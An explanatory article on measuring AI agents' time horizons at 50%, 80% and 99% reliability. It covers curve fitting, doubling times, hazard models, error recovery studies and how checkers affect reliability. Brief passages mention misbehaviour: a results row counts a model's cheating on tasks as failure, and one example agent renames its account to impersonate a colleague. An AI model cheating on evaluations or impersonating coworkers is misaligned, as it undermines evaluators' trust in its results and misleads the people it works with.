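In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *b* between about 0.8 and 1. The 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error.

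If *b* is about the same for every AI model, the formula implies that the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by a constant, so both grow at about the same rate. The choice of level still makes a large difference to when agents reach a given horizon. A factor of five between the two horizons is about 2.3 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, agents would reach an 80% horizon of five hours about 16 months after a 50% horizon of five hours.

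tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, collected METR's figures at both levels when GPT-5 came out. The table adds METR's later figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and calculates the ratio and *b* for each model.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 37 s | 5.7 | 0.80 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.91 |
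| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first estimate) | February 2026 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 | 0.53 |

Which model ranks first can depend on the reliability level. Just before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

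Opus 4.6's ratio is far outside the range of four to six. Dividing its 50% horizon by five would have given an 80% horizon of almost three hours, but METR estimated about one. Its *b* of 0.53 means that it completes some very long tasks but still fails a fair number of short ones. METR later found an error in its fitting method, described below, and correcting it lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours. An 80% horizon of around an hour would still be less than a tenth as long.

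It is hard to know whether such differences in steepness are real. In a METR research note, Barry gave every AI model the same *b*, and Nguyen and Fithian repeated the test. In both analyses, the shared value was better than separate values at predicting success on tasks left out of the fitting. The models may still differ in steepness, but this result suggests that METR has too few tasks to measure each model's steepness well, so Opus 4.6's high ratio may be partly noise.

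If evaluators use a shared *b*, the 80% horizon adds no information to the 50% horizon. Two agents with the same 50% horizon will also have the same 80% horizon, even if one is more dependable. To detect that difference, evaluators would have to look directly at how often each agent fails on short tasks.

### Published horizons and their uncertainty

The table below lists METR's published 50% horizons from GPT-5 onwards. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest result, citing the news site The Information for the claim that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

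| Model | Estimate published | Task suite | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | original | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | original | 2 h 2 min | 59 min to 4 h 12 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | original | 2 h 53 min | 1 h 21 min to 6 h 51 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |
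| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 1.1 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 2026 | 1.1 | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 2 | about a work week | – |

Kwa and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling their data 10,000 times. Each time, they drew task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and refitted the curve. Each interval is the range that contained the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

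The intervals therefore show how much a horizon might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind. They leave out uncertainty in the human times, and ErnestScribbler found that including it widens the intervals by another 14%.

Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ clearly in ability. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so a suite with unusually easy long tasks raises every model's horizon. Because the errors are largely correlated across models, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon.

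#### Running out of long tasks

To put an upper limit on an agent's horizon, evaluators need tasks so long that the agent usually fails them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.5, with an upper limit of around 20 hours, it said it didn't believe the model was that capable. The suite had too few long tasks to rule out a horizon of that length.

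The additional long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 helped only briefly. METR reported that the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an upper limit of 5.5 times its estimated horizon.

Cotra, who works at METR, attributed the high upper limit to how few long tasks Opus 4.6 consistently failed. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and consistently failed only five. When the random draws left out some of its failures, the fitted curve crossed 50% at lengths far beyond those of the tasks it had attempted. The longest task in the suite takes about 30 hours, so the upper limit of 66 hours is an extrapolation to more than twice that length.

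The lower limit is much better supported, because the suite has many tasks shorter than 5.3 hours. The result for Opus 4.6 is good evidence that its horizon on these tasks is over four hours, but very weak evidence that it is under 40 hours.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, and warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 1.1 suite. Both limits of an interval become doubtful in that range because few tasks are that long, so an error in one task's length or scoring can shift the whole result.

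#### The regularisation error

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the *regularisation* used in its curve fitting. Regularisation is a penalty on extreme parameter values, meant to keep a curve from following random noise too closely. METR had first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes. Two days after the correction, Cotra gave it as about 12 hours.

METR's public notice was a single line, but an overly strong penalty could easily produce a change in this direction. Penalising a large *b* flattens the curve. An agent like Opus 4.6 succeeds on most of the suite, so its 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The flattening would also exaggerate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

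The change of two and a half hours came from a choice in the analysis, with no new runs and no change to the agent. It is small compared with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but it would have moved the model across a limit set at 13 hours.

### How fast horizons grow

Researchers calculate a doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each leading model's horizon, plotted against its release date. Steady doubling appears as a straight line on this plot, and the slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues obtained 207 days for 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They found that linear and hyperbolic trends fitted worse than the exponential one.

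The estimated doubling time depends strongly on the starting year and somewhat on the tasks. METR calculated the following doubling times when it introduced the 1.1 suite. It did not rerun the oldest models, so the 1.1 figure for the full period uses their original horizons.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
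| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times in the right-hand column are shorter mainly because the same models had different horizons on the new suite; adding new models had little effect. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

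METR also switched to different software for running the tests, which had a smaller effect. On the original tasks, the switch lowered Opus 4.5's horizon from 289 minutes to 270.

Errors in the human times can also distort the trend if their size varies with task length. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that the benchmark's annotators underestimated the time needed for easier repairs most. Underestimating the times for short tasks lowers the horizons of weak models but hardly affects strong ones, so progress looks faster than it was.

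METR's newest suite, Time Horizon 2, eases the shortage by adding much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. But Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November 2026 report that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

Faisal gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That falls between the 1.1 suite's figures of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It is shorter than the four months that Newsroom America gives for the original chart, and much shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper. Because the starting year affects the estimate so much, 3.6 months is consistent with the recent trend continuing and isn't evidence of further acceleration.

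The work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra isn't usable without a success rate. If it is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be around one working day at the usual ratio of between four and six, or about three hours at a ratio like Opus 4.6's.

Small differences in the growth rate add up quickly in forecasts. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in autumn 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 167 hours in about seven months. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, she expected over 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if a horizon that long could be measured.

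### Testing the shape of the curve

The logistic formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the fixed relation with a *spline*, a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, and required only that predicted difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

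They also fitted a second version using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions from right and wrong answers. In this version, a task can be harder or easier than its length suggests, and tasks in the same family can share part of that difference.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. Both versions did better than the logistic curve on all 12 measures used to score the predictions, though much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval.

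Those models' horizons fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which longer tasks are hardly any harder. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The flat stretch also affects the 80% horizons of much stronger models, such as GPT-5 (25 minutes) and o3 (20 minutes). If an agent succeeds about equally often on 5-minute and 25-minute tasks, a small change in its success rate can move the point where it crosses 80% from one end of the stretch to the other. These 80% horizons are therefore probably less certain than the smooth logistic curve makes them look.

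Repeated runs give another reason to doubt the simple formula. If the runs were independent and the logistic curve gave the right chance of success for each task, a model's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. The time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model, so a horizon predicts success on any single task poorly even when it describes the average well.

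The overall trend holds despite these criticisms. Item response theory also gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores and plotted them by release date, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. They suggest that METR's method may in practice be measuring this general ability. If so, the chart reliably shows which models are better and how steadily they have improved, but readers should be more careful about treating its vertical axis as hours.

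A method called BRIDGE works in the opposite direction, using AI models' results on a task to estimate how long it would take people. This is appealing for long tasks because paying several experts to spend a week on each one is expensive. But it needs a dependable relation between difficulty and time. Within the flat stretch, tasks of nearly the same difficulty can take people 2 minutes or 30, so AI results can't distinguish the short tasks from the long ones. Lengths estimated this way also can't serve as independent evidence that human time predicts AI success.

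Nobody knows whether the relation holds for tasks much longer than 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will, and Cotra has argued that it might flatten. Several people can't easily share a one-hour debugging task, but they can divide up a month-long software project, and a project that takes years of work nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If agents could do 80-hour tasks consistently, some might manage a larger project while others did the pieces, and together they could keep making progress on projects of any size.

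A small gain in ability could then greatly lengthen the measured horizon. Cotra doubts that splitting up projects would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who never see the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, so a year of work that a team could finish in a month would count as a one-month task.

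## Estimating reliability above 80%

An agent that works without supervision may need to succeed 99 times in 100, but nobody publishes a dependable 99% horizon. Measuring such a low failure rate reliably requires much larger test suites than today's. Quoted horizons for 95% or 99% reliability come from extending a fitted curve into a range where evaluators have seen few failures, and estimates from different reasonable curves can differ there by a factor of ten or more.

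### How many tasks a 99% claim needs

An agent with a true success rate of *p* has probability *p*^*n* of passing *n* different tasks without a failure. If an agent does pass all *n* and *p*^*n* is below 5%, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is higher than *p*. Showing that the rate is above 80% takes 14 tasks, because 0.8^14 is 4.4%, and showing that it is above 99% takes about 300.

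| Success rate to show | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 99% test is also hard to pass. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 99% would complete 299 tasks without a failure only 5% of the time, and even a 99.9% agent would fail at least one task in about a quarter of such tests.

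In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. METR's 1.1 suite has 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to 30 hours. If the tasks were too alike, they might leave out the kind the agent fails at in actual use. Running 50 tasks six times each can't replace 300 different tasks, because an agent's runs on one task usually all succeed or all fail.

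A small share of faulty tasks would prevent a benchmark from measuring reliability near 99%. If 1% of the tasks have a scoring program that no agent can satisfy, an agent that never makes a mistake scores 99%, and any real agent scores less. Kwa gives the example of a benchmark where scores stop rising at 98%, which would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Keeping faults far below 1% would be difficult, given how many tasks METR had to remove or revise for the 1.1 suite.

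The tasks would also have to be very short, since an agent with a five-hour 50% horizon probably has a 99% horizon of a few minutes or less. METR says that very short tasks are harder to design and that reliable human times for them are harder to get. It expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are so similar. Even if that is right, we can't calculate the current 99% horizon from its growth rate alone.

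### The constant-hazard model

The simplest way to estimate what nobody has measured comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard rate stays the same throughout a task, for every minute of work that a person would need. The chance of success on a task of human length *t* is then:

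*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T50*)

The 50% horizon *T50* acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all five-hour tasks would complete a quarter of ten-hour tasks. For any other success rate *q*, the horizon is:

*Tq* = *T50* × ln *q* / ln 0.5

The 80%, 95% and 99% horizons are therefore about 1/3, 1/14 and 1/69 of the 50% horizon. Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by roughly ten.

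Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If a five-hour task has 30 ten-minute steps, an agent that gets each step right 97.7% of the time will finish the task only half the time, because 0.977^30 is about 0.5. The steps don't have to be equal in length or difficulty, as long as the chance of completing a stretch of work depends on its total human length and not on how it is divided. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

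Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published results for six agents. They fit some agents better than METR's logistic curves did and others worse. Ord judged by eye that the two fit about equally well overall, although his curve has only one adjustable parameter and METR's has two, and he called for a formal comparison. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is close to the third that an exponential curve predicts, given the noise.

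METR's later figures fit the constant-hazard model less well. The model implies that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR's ratios have mostly been between four and six, and its first estimate for Opus 4.6 gave nearly 14. An agent with a ratio above 3.1 fails more short tasks than the model predicts.

The table compares the model with the logistic curve for the earlier example agent, whose 50% horizon is 300 minutes and 80% horizon is 60 minutes.

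| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 min | 300 min |
| 80% | 97 min | 60 min |
| 90% | 46 min | 23 min |
| 95% | 22 min | 10 min |
| 99% | 4.3 min | 1.4 min |

The constant-hazard and logistic models give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of three, but their predicted failure rates on short tasks are hard to distinguish by testing. On a 4.3-minute task, the constant-hazard model predicts a 1% failure rate and the logistic model predicts 2.5%. An evaluator would need roughly 400 different tasks of about that length to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. The predictions differ more on 25-hour tasks, with a success rate of 3% under constant hazard and 20% under the logistic model, but METR's suite has very few tasks that long.

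The choice of curve also affects forecasts. An agent's 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after its 50% horizon with a constant hazard, and nearly eight with the logistic curve. Ord put the delay at about four years, using the seven-month doubling time of 2025. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reported in late 2026, the delay would be 22 months with a constant hazard and 28 months with the logistic curve.

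### Fits with a falling hazard

In a January 2026 blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which adds a second number, *k*, to Ord's model:

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T50*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part becomes less likely to fail. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine that wears out.

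Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model he tested. The leading models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, and newer or larger ones had no consistent advantage. Their overall failure rate had fallen substantially, but the pattern of failure over the length of a task had hardly changed.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded by every model's *k* being below 1 rather than by the better fit, since a curve with an extra adjustable number will nearly always fit somewhat better. If *k* is below 1, agents would do better than his original model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. A *k* of 0.6, which Ord takes as typical, would give the example agent a 95% horizon of 4 minutes and a 99% horizon of 16 seconds.

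The data don't show whether the Weibull or the logistic curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. In his research note for METR (2026), Barry found that the Weibull predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting about as well as most versions of the logistic curve, though not quite as well as the version with a shared steepness. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared exponential and logistic curves on mathematical puzzles and found that they ranked models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

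Curves that agree at moderate success rates can still give very different horizons at high ones. Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what the logistic curve gives. The size of such a gap depends partly on how the curves are fitted. If both have to pass through the example agent's 50% and 80% horizons, the Weibull gives 44 seconds at 99%, about half the logistic figure. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds its shape more plausible, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

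Careless slips on easy tasks also complicate these estimates because they flatten the logistic curve. Barry measured the effect by altering Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

As one remedy, Barry tried capping the success rate at 99.5%, reasoning that people also fail trivial tasks about once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With the same cap, the example agent's 99% horizon would drop from 1.4 minutes to about 40 seconds, and it would have no 99.9% horizon. Whether agents have such a cap matters more at these reliability levels than the shape of the rest of the curve.

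#### How human testers compare

The success rate of METR's human testers also falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would put their success rate at about 6% for 12-hour tasks. Ord read their actual rate off METR's chart as above 20%. Hamilton's fit gave them a *k* of 0.37, well below any leading model's.

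Both writers plausibly suggest that people may be better than agents at correcting their own mistakes, but the testers' results are weak evidence for this. Ord points out that pooling people of different ability produces the same pattern, because mostly the stronger ones succeed on long tasks. Many testers also gave up early because of how METR paid them. With a *k* of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, the curve would give experienced programmers a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second. The curve clearly doesn't describe how reliable they are at short tasks, so the gap in *k* between people and agents is little help in deciding which to trust with a short task.

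### Whether the hazard really falls within a task

A hazard curve that falls across many tasks doesn't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through one of them. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but at each task length, half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 20 hours. Its average success rate would be 73% on one-hour tasks and 38% on eight-hour tasks. If all the tasks had the same constant hazard, 73% at one hour would mean 8% at eight hours. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from those with the 20-hour half-life.

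Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as METR usually finds, the logistic curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. A Weibull fit with *k* below 1 does not determine which of these is true either. More tasks of the same kind would make the curve more precise but would still not show which is true.

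Repeated runs contain more information. If the hazard on each task is constant, passing the same task four times in a row is as likely as passing one task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four straight successes should be a quarter of the single-run horizon. A falling hazard would make it shorter still. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the single-run horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-success horizon, which suggests a rising hazard if anything.

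Zhao reanalysed METR's runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The reanalysis favoured a rising hazard for each of the five strongest models in the original data. This preference for a rising hazard was less stable on the 1.1 suite, and it disappeared for all ten strong models there when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

This reading also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where each answer feeds into the next step. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48, even though the first 24 steps were identical. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains.

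These were puzzles, and nobody has run the same test on agents doing software work. If long software tasks also begin with more material to read, their early stages may be harder for an agent, and evaluators can't distinguish this effect from a rising hazard using only success rates at the end of the task. Zhao suggests that evaluators record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints and give agents some tasks in both a short and a long version.

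### Where errors enter and whether agents recover

Reading agents' runs step by step can show some of what the curves leave out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web searches or reading files, and uses Claude to trace each failure to the earliest error that led to it.

In the larger of their two collections, which supplied 88 of the runs, half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. The failure typically became visible another two thirds of the run later. Most of the errors were invented facts or wrong decisions made with adequate information.

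The researchers also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns, until the run ended.

In 68 of the failed runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of them. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. No response fully removed the error. Agents often changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

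These figures can't give a recovery rate because the sample included only failed runs, so it would have left out runs where an agent corrected an early mistake and succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes successful runs as well as failed ones. Human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, and they never noticed the mistake in 38.5%.

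After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of cases when repairing software, but in only 19% when operating a computer through a terminal. Failing tests and error messages alerted the software agents to problems they had missed. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their mistake in only about one run in seven. Terminal tasks made up almost three quarters of the sample, so the overall recovery rate of 30.5% would understate recovery on well-tested code.

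These results complicate the model of a task as a chain of independent steps. A single mistake often doesn't cause a software task to fail, so the hazard depends on how often agents make mistakes and how many they fail to correct. If an agent's recovery rate rose from 72% to 86%, half as many mistakes would be fatal. Under constant hazard, every horizon would then double, even if the agent made mistakes just as often.

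Mistakes also cluster. In software work, Rahman and colleagues found that 3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. Multiplying the success rates of steps as if they were independent would therefore give a misleading success rate for the whole task.

The early errors are consistent with a falling hazard, but they could have other causes. On tasks that an agent completes half the time, a constant hazard would put the typical fatal error about 42% of the way through, much later than the 18% that Wang and colleagues found. Their tasks may have been much too hard for the agents, which would also make the first error come earlier. Agents that go wrong can also get stuck in loops, which lengthens the run and makes the error appear earlier as a fraction of it.

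*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that coding agents' failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until it is too late to recover. Together, the studies are good evidence that early errors cause a large share of failures, but they don't provide a value of *k* for calculating a 99% horizon.

### Which extrapolations are defensible

An 80% horizon is a rough estimate from data. Barry found that fitting other reasonable curves raised it by up to 100% for recent models. A report of an 80% horizon should name the task suite and the curve, and give the confidence interval and the observed success rate on tasks of about that length. Readers need the observed rate because the curve may give an 80% horizon of one hour even though the agent passed only 70% of the tasks near that length.

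At 90% and 95% reliability, a range of horizons from several curves is defensible if the report calls it an extrapolation. For the example agent, the 95% horizon is 10 minutes on the logistic curve, 7 minutes on a Weibull curve through the same two horizons, and 4 minutes with Ord's typical *k*. Constant hazard gives 22 minutes, which is best treated as an optimistic limit because the same model predicts an 80% horizon of 97 minutes. The estimated 80% horizon is 60 minutes.

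The 50% horizon is also uncertain. If it could be half or twice as long, the range of 4 to 22 minutes widens to 2 to 44 minutes. A fair label would be "95% horizon: 2 to 44 minutes (extrapolated from 50% and 80% horizons on software tasks, not measured)."

A 99% horizon calculated this way is too uncertain to support a claim that an agent is safe to leave alone. For the same agent, the four curves give values from 16 seconds to over 4 minutes, before allowing for a ceiling on reliability or uncertainty in the 50% horizon. The estimate can still help in planning a direct test, since it shows that the tasks would have to be minutes long rather than hours. Anyone who reports it should give the whole range and say that no test has confirmed it.

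For a claim that depends on 99% reliability, the evaluator should test the particular work the agent will do. If the agent will update software packages, the evaluator should test it on about 300 different updates, chosen to cover the variety it will meet, and count every failure. No failures in 300 would support the claim with 95% confidence. With three failures, the observed rate would be exactly 99%, but the evaluator could claim only that the true rate is above about 97%. The report should state the number of tasks, the number of failures and this lower limit, and apply the result only to updates of the kind tested.

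## Choosing the reliability level a claim needs

Testing an agent on 300 package updates is worth the expense only if the job needs 99% reliability. Many jobs don't, and a few need far more. The right level depends on the work and on what happens after a mistake, so an evaluator can't determine it from the agent's test results.

### Four questions about failure

Anyone choosing a level can start by asking:

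1. What does a failure cost? A poor draft costs the time to rewrite it, but a wrong bank transfer may cost the whole sum.
2. Would anyone notice the failure before it did harm? A program that crashes is hard to miss, while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unseen for months.
3. How long does checking take, compared with doing the work?
4. Can the agent try again? It can rewrite a piece of code many times, but it can't take back an email.

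A rough calculation turns the answers into a success rate. Let *H* be the hours a person would need for the task, *c* the hours needed to check the agent's work, *d* the share of failures that the check catches, and *L* the cost of a missed failure, measured in hours of work. If the person redoes whatever fails the check, delegating a task takes *c* + (1 − *p*)(*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*) hours on average, where *p* is the agent's success rate. Delegating saves time only if this is less than *H*, so the agent's failure rate has to be below:

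(*H* − *c*) / (*dH* + (1 − *d*)*L*)

With no check, *c* and *d* are zero, so the limit is *H*/*L*. The table shows both limits for a five-hour task, assuming an hour of checking catches 90% of failures.

| Cost of a missed failure | Success rate needed with the check | Success rate needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 27% | 50% |
| 100 hours | 72% | 95% |
| 1,000 hours | 96% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 hours | 99.6% | 99.95% |

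*L* has to be an average that includes the worst failures. If one missed failure in a hundred causes a loss of 10,000 hours and the rest cause almost none, the average loss is about 100 hours, even though the typical missed failure is nearly harmless.

### Proofs, reviewed work and unattended work

A mathematician who wants a formal proof, written so that a program can check every step, can accept a very low success rate. The program rejects invalid proofs, so a failed attempt wastes only computing time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would produce at least one proof 95% of the time. She needs a high pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, with *k* as large as her budget allows. She still has to read the formal statement of the theorem, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

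Misuse can work the same way. An attacker who tests an attack on his own copy of some software learns at once whether it worked and can keep trying. So a developer who argues that an agent is too weak to help such an attacker shouldn't rely on its 80% horizon, or even its 50% horizon. The earlier example agent, with a 50% horizon of five hours, would still complete one in five tasks that take a person 25 hours.

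When a person reviews every result, the average success rate determines how much time the agent saves. Suppose a reviewer needs an hour to check a five-hour task, never misses an error, and redoes the failures. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time saves nothing. At 50% it saves an average of an hour and a half per task, and at 80% it saves three hours. It doesn't matter whether the agent fails predictably on certain tasks or at random on all of them, since the reviewer checks everything anyway.

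Better agents may save less time than this suggests. In his note for METR, Kwa says that an agent needing half as many human corrections will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each correction will take more work. If moving from 50% to 80% success also doubled the review time to two hours, the agent would save two hours per task instead of three.

An agent that works unattended must be almost perfectly reliable if its errors can't be reversed. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a year with a 99% success rate will get about ten of them wrong. At 99.9%, it still has a 63% chance of making at least one wrong payment. To have a 95% chance of making no errors in a year, it needs a success rate of about 99.995% per payment, and an evaluator would need to see it complete more than 58,000 different test payments without a failure to show that.

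Few companies would pay for such a test. It would be cheaper to hold each payment for a day, cap the amounts, or ask a person to approve unusual payments. These measures give someone a chance to catch an error while it can still be reversed, so the agent no longer needs to be nearly perfect.

### What checking and retrying add

Checks matter most in long jobs, where an error at any stage can spoil the result. Suppose an agent gets each stage right with probability *p*. A checker catches a share *d* of the failures, never rejects good work, and sends each caught failure back for another attempt. Every attempt then ends in one of three ways:

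- The work is right and the checker accepts it, with probability *p*.
- The work is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).
- The work is wrong and the checker rejects it, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. The agent starts the stage again.

A rejection only restarts the process, so the chance that accepted work is right depends on the two kinds of acceptance:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

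A checker that catches a fraction *d* of failures multiplies the odds that the work is right by 1/(1 − *d*), so catching 90% of failures improves the odds tenfold. At a success rate of 80%, the odds rise from 4:1 to 40:1, which is a 97.6% chance that the work is right. The table shows the effect on a job with 20 stages.

| Success per attempt | Failures caught | Accepted stages that are right | All 20 stages right | Attempts per stage |
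|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 80% | 1% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 97.6% | 61% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 90% | 90.9% | 15% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 61% | 2.0 |

A good checker can make up for a weaker agent. An agent with a 50% success rate needs a checker that misses only one failure in 40 to match an agent with an 80% success rate and a checker that misses one in ten.

A checker does less damage by rejecting some correct work than by missing failures. If the checker in the second row also rejected a fifth of the correct stages, the chance of getting all 20 right would fall from 61% to 54%, and the agent would need about 1.5 attempts per stage.

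#### When retries aren't independent

The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, but an agent that fails a task once will usually fail it again. The next table models a checker that catches 90% of failures, with a person taking over when the attempts run out. It uses GPT-5's pattern near its horizon, where it always succeeds on a third of tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest.

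| Attempts allowed | Accepted work that is right | Tasks left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 45% |
| 2 | 87% | 34% |
| 3 | 84% | 27% |
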